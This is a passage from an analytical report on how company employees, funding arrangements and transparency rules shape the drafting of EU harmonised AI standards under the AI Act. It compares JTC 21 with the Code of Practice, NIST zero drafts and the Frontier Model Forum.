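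The second claim is that whoever edits an early text shapes later ones. The main source is JTC 21's dashboard from autumn 2024, which shows that company employees edited most of the ISO/IEC texts with a listed editor. It also rates more than a third of the standards in development as highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC standards. By comparison, at the end of 2023, 35 per cent of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from ISO, and 81 per cent of CENELEC's were direct adoptions from IEC. The measures differ, but the AI committee does not seem to have borrowed more than other committees do.

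Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, described how early contributions can shape a standard even without an international text to start from. A project often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company can submit its existing internal policy, and a standard close to that policy will be cheap for the company to follow. A consumer group would have to write its contribution from scratch in the few weeks available.

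The history of EN 18286 shows that an early draft is influential but not decisive. Opponents of ISO/IEC 42001 had to go through someone else's text line by line and justify each departure, but they still departed from it on the most important point. An editor's influence over smaller points would be visible only in successive drafts, which JTC 21 does not publish.

The third claim, that delegates from several countries sometimes speak for one company, rests on the anonymous story about a shared line manager and on Camille Dornier's recollection of colleagues defending one another's comments. Shrishak described the same strategy, but as what he would do if he were Google. None of them identified a clause that a company won this way, so their accounts are evidence of how companies may argue for a position, not of how often they succeed.

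| Claim | Documents | Named witnesses | Anonymous witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 | None public | None directly | One expert on both committees |
| ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act | Two Commission replies | Hallensleben | The same expert |
| SC 42 favours recommendations | Titles and scopes, in part | Hallensleben, about stakeholders generally | The same expert |
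| Early editors set the frame | JTC 21's dashboard, in part | Shrishak, about company policies | The same expert |
| Delegates from several countries speak for one company | None public | Dornier | One expert with long experience |

One anonymous expert apparently supplied much of the testimony for the first four claims, so they are not independent of one another. The expert was well placed to know, and the Commission's replies confirm the part of the account that outsiders can check. There is little other evidence for the claim about Big Tech's push.

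### Drafting under emergency measures

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved a small drafting group and the option of skipping the Formal Vote. These measures could change who writes the remaining texts. The two bodies had told Euronews (2025) in April that the work would run into 2026 and that they were taking "extraordinary measures" to speed it up. On 30 September, two weeks before approving the drafting group, the boards froze new AI projects that the Commission had not requested.

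CEN-CENELEC describes the members of the drafting group only as "already-active experts". Its announcement doesn't give their names or employers, or explain how JTC 21 would choose them. Choosing people who are already active makes sense when time is short, because newcomers need months to learn the procedures, but it also favours anyone whose employer has paid for years of regular attendance. The group could still include civil society members, since the few on JTC 21 are also very active.

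Other people can still object in the working groups and at the enquiry. The Commission also said it would assess every requested standard before the enquiry, so its officials might catch a serious gap while the drafters can still fix it. These checks are more likely to catch errors than to change the drafters' choices, because a working group that receives a nearly finished text under a tight deadline has little time to propose a different one.

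CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the Annex III organisations, the EU-funded groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. The Commission supported the measures. But MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people involved had already voiced opposition. ETUC's newsletter also mentions concerns among some working group experts, and reports that the chair took these concerns into account when preparing a plan to carry out the measures. It does not say what the concerns were or whom the experts worked for.

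In a January 2026 presentation to officers of European technical committees, ETUC (2026) called its formal right to give an opinion on standards "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". It said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. Neither ETUC's newsletters nor CEN-CENELEC's announcement records a position from industry. Companies probably disagreed among themselves, since only some of them gain from delay.

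The working group for EN 18286 agreed on the text on the first day of the boards' three-day October meeting, before any new drafting group could have worked on it, so the standard can't be used to judge how well the emergency drafting works. The emergency measures were meant to deliver the other standards by the end of 2026, and in October the main drafts on risk management and human oversight were still in development.

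### Explanations other than company influence

Haste explains some of the gaps in the drafts. The risk management group set aside contributions to a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. Portail Qualité lists a technical report with a checklist of AI risks among JTC 21's projects, which is probably the same work. A technical report provides information without setting requirements. The deadline is enough to explain why the main standard went ahead without a binding list of risks to check, though a vendor might be glad not to have one.

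Deadlines explain the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 less well. Adopting the existing text would have been fastest, so even people with no commercial interest had a reason to support it. The Commission badly wanted the standards on time but still rejected that option.

Some of the science is also immature. In December 2025, JTC 21's groups on datasets and bias did not yet have a working draft, and the dataset group was asking for more contributions. Other industries have practised quality management for decades, so it is not surprising that it came first. This immaturity could explain why the standards that deal most directly with a system's behaviour are furthest behind, even if nobody obstructed them.

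International alignment is harder to separate from company influence, because large companies have a commercial interest in it. Hallensleben said that global players want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. But the Commission thinks some international texts may serve European interests, partly because many European experts helped to write them. For example, JTC 21 is letting ISO and IEC lead the standard on logging. Shrishak objects that compatible standards mainly help companies that sell in several jurisdictions and do little for small firms. A preference for international texts is therefore consistent with company influence, but CEN and CENELEC's ordinary rules would also produce it.

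The strongest rival explanation may be that rights are hard to turn into tests. The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Engineers cannot determine how many wrongful rejections are acceptable by measurement, as they can determine whether a toy catches fire. The European Ombudsman noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

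Committee members can agree on a procedure even when they disagree about what result is acceptable. Hallensleben acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus on processes and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak gave the example of a standard that requires a company to take a certain number of steps to detect and reduce bias. The company could take every step and still sell a system that discriminates.

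JTC 21's project on bias shows how a standard can leave a hard choice to the vendor. According to the description in ETUC's December newsletter, the standard was to cover "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", as judged by their own specification of the system. The provider is the vendor, and the deployer is the organisation using the system. If the final text kept this approach, a vendor that never specified equal treatment of older applicants might not have to look for bias against them. The description also refers to the context of the AI Act, which may rule out such a narrow reading. As in the dispute over risk, the company's own aims help to decide what counts as a problem. Company delegates may have asked for the wording on bias, or the drafters may have found no other way to define unwanted bias.

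The European Commission's February 2025 review of all the drafts does not settle which explanation is best. The Commission reported that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Too little detail would usually suit vendors, because they could choose the easiest way to comply. Poorly coordinated standards would help hardly anyone. The Commission did not say whether the requirements were too vague or too specific, or who had proposed them, so its findings cannot be used to test the prediction that captured drafts fall short in the direction companies asked for.

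### Where industry lost

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only clear case in which a position attributed to large companies lost. Corporate Europe Observatory treats the definition of risk as a second conflict. It would be a separate defeat for the companies if JTC 21 also kept the ISO definition out of its other standards, but the most important of these, on risk management, is unfinished.

Two other cases are less clear. The Commission sent back the cybersecurity draft in late 2025, but nobody has shown that the faults it found were there at a company's request. The Commission also decided to have its own staff assess the AI standards, which affected who reviews them but not what they contain. It had previously used Ernst & Young to assess draft standards, a consultancy that also works for companies in the industry and has people on JTC 21.

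Companies therefore have one definite loss and one possible loss, and there is no documented case of a company winning a disputed clause in a harmonised AI standard. This doesn't mean that companies usually lose, because their wins are harder to document. The Commission explains its refusals when asked, while a company that persuades a working group to make a test optional does so in a confidential meeting.

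The minutes could correct this bias, but the public has no settled right to see them. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on access to finished harmonised standards but not on access to minutes or lists of participants. The Ombudsman later found that the Commission gives standards a "meaningful substantive review" before it approves them. What happened to ISO/IEC 42001 supports this finding, at least where a draft openly conflicts with the law. The Commission has a harder time refusing a clause that is merely weaker than it could have been, because it says it cannot interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

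## Rules and drafting arrangements meant to reduce dependence on employers

The Commission will usually let through a clause that is lawful but weak, so protection against weak clauses has to come earlier. It can come from rules about who sits, votes and pays while a committee is drafting, or from having people outside the committee write the text. Standards bodies and governments have tried both. Most of their remedies limit how many seats or votes an employer can have. Few pay for participants' time, although that time makes up most of the cost of a seat.

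### Limits on seats and votes

Under the traditional balance test of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers, no single interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on the body that votes on a safety standard. For other standards, a category only has to fall short of a majority. These limits are meant to stop vendors from outvoting everyone else. The developer defines the categories and has to consider at least producers, users and a general-interest group. A committee that exceeds the limit has to look for members from other categories, unless ANSI has approved a different formula.

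JTC 21 has no such one-third limit, but Corporate Europe Observatory's list of 143 people shows how one would work. Suppose they were a US committee voting on a safety standard, and the 54 company employees counted as one category. That category would have 38 per cent of the seats, so either ten of its members would have to leave or 19 people from other categories would have to join. If the 24 consultants also counted as industry, 46 industry members would have to leave or 91 people from other categories would have to join. But if the standards developer split the 54 employees evenly into companies that sell AI and companies that buy or test it, each category would have 19 per cent, and the committee would comply without changing its members. The way the categories are defined therefore affects the result at least as much as the one-third figure does.

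The limit also covers only the body that votes, so a handful of employees from one industry can still write the draft. ANSI's rules require a test for dominance only when someone affected by the standard complains in writing, so enforcement depends on people who may already be short of time. In the Allied Tube case, the proposal to allow plastic conduit passed the expert panel but lost at the annual meeting, so a cap on the panel would not have changed the outcome.

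Many US safety codes come from committees with limits of this kind, but showing what the limits contributed would require comparing similar committees with and without them. The nearest evidence is Baron and Kanevskaia's study of chairs, which favoured explicit balance rules over asking people for their personal views but did not test a cap on seats.

ANSI does not pay people to fill the other seats. If the 19 extra people each spent ten hours a month on one standard, at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, their time would cost $228,000 a year. If nobody pays for that time, a committee can meet the limit only by removing vendors' engineers, and it then loses people who know how the systems fail.

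Some bodies instead give each employer one vote, however many people it sends. The IEEE imposed this rule on its mobile broadband group in 2007, and it also runs projects set up with organisations as the members. Voting by company directly addresses the problem of one employer filling a meeting with its staff, but it would do less to reduce industry's overall share. Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Amazon and DEKRA had 16 people between them on the JTC 21 list. One vote per company would leave them with five votes, and the company share would fall from 38 per cent to about 33 per cent if nobody else's votes changed.

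Companies can also easily get round the rule by working through consultants or friendly firms, as Microsoft's partners showed in Sweden. A committee has to know who pays each consultant before it can merge their votes. A working group that decides by consensus may hardly ever vote, so its convenor would gain more from knowing that several objectors have the same employer than from merging their votes.

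A less obvious drawback of company voting is that it treats every engineer as her employer's delegate. Under a rule of personal participation, an engineer who thinks her company is wrong can say so and have her view count. When each company has a single vote, her dissent counts only if her employer agrees to it. This may matter little on committees where delegates already follow instructions, but on other committees it removes independence that engineers still have.

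The EU has taken certain votes on standards away from companies. Under Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which has applied since July 2023, only representatives of the national standards bodies may accept or refuse a Commission request for standards, start the necessary projects, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. The rule was aimed at ETSI, where a company's votes rise with its turnover. When the Commission proposed the rule in 2022, it complained that some multinationals had more votes at ETSI than the bodies that represent everyone with an interest.

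The 2022 rule has changed little for AI, because the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, whose national members already made the decisions the rule covers. National delegates sit on the technical boards that voted in October 2025 to give the most delayed AI drafts to a small group of experts. That vote seems to have complied fully with the rule, but it gave more of the writing to people who were already active.

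The rule also depends on national bodies representing a wider public than companies do. They often do, but companies supplied at least half the members of the three national AI committees whose lists Corporate Europe Observatory analysed. A multinational that loses its weighted vote at ETSI can still send staff to national committees, which costs little for a large company. The rule is probably best at stopping a few very large members from openly outvoting everyone else. It does not help a charity that cannot afford to join the national committee. Its main drawback is that people with less technical knowledge than ETSI's members may make the final decision, though companies still do the drafting.

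### Public money for a seat

The EU's grants to the Annex III organisations address the cost of labour more directly. The European Commission reported the average yearly amounts to the European Ombudsman, and they cover standards work on all subjects. The number of experts in the table is how many each grant would fund if a full-time expert cost €170,000 a year and the organisation spent nothing on anything else.

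| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average yearly grant | Full-time experts at most | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | 10 | Convenes Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | 8 | Has experts in all working groups |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | 5 | Mainly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | 2 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group |

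Together the four organisations receive about €4.2 million a year, enough for 25 experts at most. The real number must be lower because the grants also pay for coordinating members, policy work, publicity and reports to the Commission. Following every JTC 21 draft could take 350 hours a month. At €100 an hour, that would cost €420,000 a year, more than ETUC's whole grant, so ETUC has to choose which drafts to read.

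The grants have clearly given the four organisations a presence in standards work. SBS and ETUC proposed the inclusiveness task group, which started in January 2023, and ANEC later supplied a co-chair. In April 2025, ANEC set up a task force on AI and consumers. According to the European Commission, the four organisations' funding and participation in technical discussions both rose between 2015 and 2023. Its 2025 evaluation of the EU's standardisation law found that the grants mostly offset the costs of taking part.

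It is much harder to tell whether the money has changed any AI standard. The organisations hold offices but have no vote of their own, so they have to persuade national bodies. The most valuable office is convenor, but a convenor is supposed to judge consensus neutrally, so cannot argue very hard for small firms and may need a colleague to do it. The organisations told the evaluators that scattered participation at national level weakens them in Europe, and that they struggle to contribute to international standards. JTC 21 has adopted many texts from SC 42, so a group funded only for European work may join after others have made the main choices.

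Public funding also makes these critics financially dependent on the Commission, which requests the standards and decides whether to cite the result. They might hesitate to oppose a text that the Commission badly wants on time. There is no sign of this in the AI work, and ETUC openly complains about how little power it has. But an organisation that depends on a grant has to consider whether it will be renewed, much as an employee has to consider whether she will keep her job.

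ANEC, ECOS and ETUC receive operating grants, which pay for running costs, while SBS receives action grants, which pay for a defined set of activities. If disputes last for years, operating grants should be more useful because they can keep the same person on a committee until the end. The Commission has also funded a project to help civil society groups and small firms take part. Other groups active in JTC 21 have no Annex III status, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

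Of the remedies inside committees, this one best fits the evidence on costs. It is also cheap relative to industry spending. The €4.2 million a year has to cover every product in the EU that relies on harmonised standards.

### Disclosure and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Caps and company votes depend on knowing who employs or hires each member. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. DG CONNECT, the department responsible, replied on 28 August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations.

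That reply depends on what it means to hold a document. The European Commission later told the Ombudsman that five officials in DG CONNECT's AI unit can log in to JTC 21's folders on a platform that belongs to CEN and ISO. EU law gives the public access to documents in an institution's possession, which may not include files that officials can read on someone else's website. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to reconsider but didn't, so nobody tested whether the law covers these files.

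Corporate Europe Observatory had meanwhile taken its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, filing case 1974/2025/MIK on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It based its legal argument on the 2016 ruling that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In March 2024, as Euronews reported, the Court of Justice overturned a lower court's decision and found an overriding public interest in giving two non-profit organisations access to such standards. The group argued that the openness the Court required for finished standards should extend to how committees write them.

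The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) announced an investigation into transparency, inclusiveness and accountability. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, also demanded to inspect documents, including any that the Commission considered confidential.

The European Commission mainly replied that applying its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rule to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers. This is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't address the request for disclosure. The Commission's 2016 rules on expert groups require people appointed in a personal capacity to declare that they have no conflict. They also allow organisations to join as open representatives of an interest if they are on the EU's register of lobbyists. The Commission had some reason to read the proposal strictly, since experts in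 JTC 21's working groups do speak in a personal capacity. But it could have adopted the second arrangement, in which a vendor's engineer openly represents the vendor. The IEEE did roughly this in 2006, and Intel and Qualcomm kept their places.

The Commission's other main defence was that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell standards. Free drafts might well reduce sales, and standards bodies might then have to charge members more, which would hurt the poorest participants first. But publishing a list of experts' employers seems unlikely to reduce CEN's sales. The Commission treated membership lists and draft texts together and said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model.

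One argument for some secrecy is that the confidentiality in JTC 21's code of conduct may let an employee admit a doubt that her employer would not want to hear. Publishing full minutes with names could make her more cautious, but publishing a list of members and sponsors would not, because it would leave out what each person said.

CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more to inform the public about AI than about other standards. They pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. These help people find out what exists, but are less useful for learning how a clause came about. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. The task group has also proposed measures to make JTC 21 more inclusive,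 but the people they are meant to include cannot read them because they are on the members' platform.

By April 2026, the European Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission had explained how it monitors the standards work. She still wanted to know what legal means the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open, and how it would handle requests for minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting with officials before 16 June.

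On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman cleared the Commission of maladministration. She credited it with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and working to bring in more civil society groups, but also made a series of suggestions on transparency. The European Ombudsman's news item published two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), focused its headline on the request for more transparency.

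An independent investigator saw the Commission's files and found no maladministration, but thought the process should be more open. The first finding supports the Commission and the second supports Corporate Europe Observatory. Because the inquiry was about the Commission's conduct, it did not establish whether companies dominate JTC 21, and the finding of no maladministration is not evidence that they don't. The investigator's suggestions do not bind the Commission, let alone CEN and CENELEC.

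The Commission's request for AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups to participate. The Commission could do more without excluding any engineers from the drafting. It could ask for a breakdown of members by source of funding and publish it, and the EU could attach conditions to the money it gives CEN and CENELEC under framework agreements.

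Part of the Commission's argument is already out of date. Even under the Commission's own interpretation, the public has had a right to access the text of EN 18286 since the standard took legal effect in October, but still not the minutes of the meetings that produced it.

### Checks after the drafting

Some protections do not require anyone to join a committee. The European Commission assesses finished standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the Commission, the text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Requirements should apply to the product's design and properties, not to a company's competence or resources. These criteria are meant to prevent vagueness that would let a vendor pick the cheapest way to comply. They work better for lift buttons than for AI, since a standard on quality management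 can hardly be limited to properties of the product.

A national government or the European Parliament can also object formally after the Commission has cited a standard. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. This gives the side that lost in the committee another chance if it can convince a government to object. The objector must show that the standard does not entirely satisfy the law's requirements, so clauses that are lawful but weak again can't be challenged this way. Companies may also have built their procedures around the standard by then.

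The law behind these arrangements is under revision. *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, reports that the European Commission planned to propose a new version at the end of the third quarter of 2026, as part of a package called the European Product Act. The package would also include new rules on product legislation and market surveillance. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), from the construction equipment association CECE, gives the same timetable, which officials had presented in April. The October 2026 proposal to cut the average time a standard takes from six years to four seems to be the result, a few weeks later than planned. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it will probably come too late for the first set of AI standards.

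Developing standards faster would not necessarily reduce the work of participating. An expert who spends ten hours a month on a standard for six years gives it 720 hours. Fitting the same work into four years takes 15 hours a month. A large company can assign another engineer to the project, while a volunteer may have to drop out. A shorter schedule would help poorer participants only if it removed some of the work, such as repeated rounds of comments on the same clause.

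*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, calls for independent and participatory oversight of both the standards and companies' assessments of their own compliance. Overseeing both makes sense because a vendor that assesses its own product may also have helped write the standard.

### Drafting outside the committees

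Governments and companies have also produced AI safety texts without putting a standards committee in charge of the first draft. These arrangements differ in who writes the text and who pays for it.

| Text | Who writes it | Who pays for the writing | How others contribute | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 standard | Editor and working group | Mostly employers and clients | Mainly at the public enquiry | National bodies, then the Commission for legal effect |
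| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent chairs and vice-chairs | Mostly public and academic institutions | Written comments, meetings and workshops | The Commission and national governments |
| NIST zero draft | US government staff | US taxpayers | Comments to the agency | A standards body, after its own process |
| Frontier Model Forum report | The forum's staff and members | AI companies | At the forum's invitation | The forum |

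The EU's Code of Practice, which covers frontier models, is the most ambitious of these arrangements. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, most of them from universities and research institutes. These experts could not have financial interests that might compromise their independence. Almost 1,000 participants joined the process, which opened in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts for comment, then the final version on 10 July 2025.

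The Commission applied a conflict-of-interest rule to the drafters. Vendors' employees, who know the models best, could explain what was feasible but did not decide the wording. JTC 21 could similarly require independence only of its convenors and editors. It would then have to pay them, since few people without an employer's support can spend two days a week on a draft.

The arrangement also let the public see changes between drafts. The early drafts would have required signatories to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. Civil society groups objected, which they could do because both versions were public. If JTC 21 made a similar change between two working drafts, only its members would know.

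Companies still had better access than most other participants. Providers of general-purpose models met the chairs in separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, complained in 2025 that other participants were mostly limited to large online meetings, where they could vote for one another's questions. The Commission said the drafters needed to hear from providers in detail because providers are the ones who have to follow the Code. It promised that all participants would receive minutes of the workshops.

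This justification is reasonable up to a point, because a drafter who has never trained a frontier model needs to ask people who have. But the Code also affects people whom a model might harm, and they had no equivalent meetings. Others can read the minutes only after a meeting, so they can't dispute a company's claims about cost or feasibility while the chairs are still listening. A better arrangement would have included a few independent specialists in the same workshops, perhaps under a duty of confidentiality.

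Nobody has shown that the workshops caused the change on discrimination. Some researchers also wanted the Code to focus on dangers specific to the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. Companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Refusing to sign may be a bargaining tactic, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that providers simply wrote the Code themselves.

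Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that Corporate Europe Observatory was taking another complaint to the Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. Paying for independent chairs does not guarantee independence if the people who organise the meetings and process the comments also work for the industry, because they can affect which comments reach the chairs and in what form. The allegation alone does not show that the consultancies did this.

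The Code was also drafted quickly, in a little over nine months, compared with 21 months from project approval to publication for EN 18286. Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft. A company with a legal department can manage that, but a small charity may need two weeks just to work out which sections concern it. The Commission did not generally pay participants for their time, so the process took drafting away from employers but did little to change who could afford to take part.

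The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, is trying to intervene before standards bodies begin drafting. In March 2025, it announced a pilot project for "zero drafts", which NIST staff prepare with public comments and then offer to a standards body as a starting point. The first topics included testing and the documentation of datasets and models. Anyone can comment without joining a committee or paying a fee.

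Zero drafts address the empty page that Kris Shrishak described, because a public agency writes the first text before a company can. The agency's name should also help the draft get attention. But this protection ends when the standards body takes over, because its members can amend or discard the text. Someone then has to attend meetings for years to defend it. Unless NIST sends its own staff at taxpayers' expense, the draft will depend on the same employer-funded experts as any other.

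The record is too short to judge. A fair test would be to compare a NIST zero draft with the published standard and check which requirements the committee made optional. This would be easier than for most standards because the starting text is public. Other countries may be wary of a draft from the US government, particularly on subjects where US companies lead the market.

AI safety institutes could supply experience of testing the most capable models, which NIST's standards staff may lack. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST) employ specialists on public salaries and have tested companies' models, sometimes before release. These specialists can challenge a vendor's claim that a test is impossible or too expensive, which few consumer groups or trade unions could do.

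The institutes are not fully independent of AI companies or governments. They have relied largely on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, so a company that dislikes their positions on a committee could become less cooperative about access. Governments also set the institutes' priorities and can change them, and both institutes replaced the word "safety" in their names in 2025. So far they have contributed mostly through their own guidance and test results, which a committee may use or ignore. Assigning some of their staff to SC 42 for several years would cost little compared with what they already spend on testing.

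The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, depends entirely on employers, but readers of its reports can easily see who paid for them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it as a non-profit organisation in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the members fund it. The forum publishes reports on how to test frontier models and manage their risks, and it helps members share information about threats and weaknesses.

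The forum may produce better technical work on frontier models than a formal committee could, because several of its members have largely stayed out of formal committees. But rivalry between members is unlikely to help on questions such as whether an outside auditor should be able to delay a release, because that power would disadvantage all of them.

Its reports are not binding, so it would influence law through texts that other people write. It could prepare AI companies for that work as consortia prepared the 3GPP members in Leiponen's study. If the Commission requests a standard for frontier models, the companies could arrive at the first meeting with agreed definitions, tested methods and several years of joint drafts. The published Code would be the obvious alternative starting point, but the independent chairs who wrote it would need someone to pay for them to take part.
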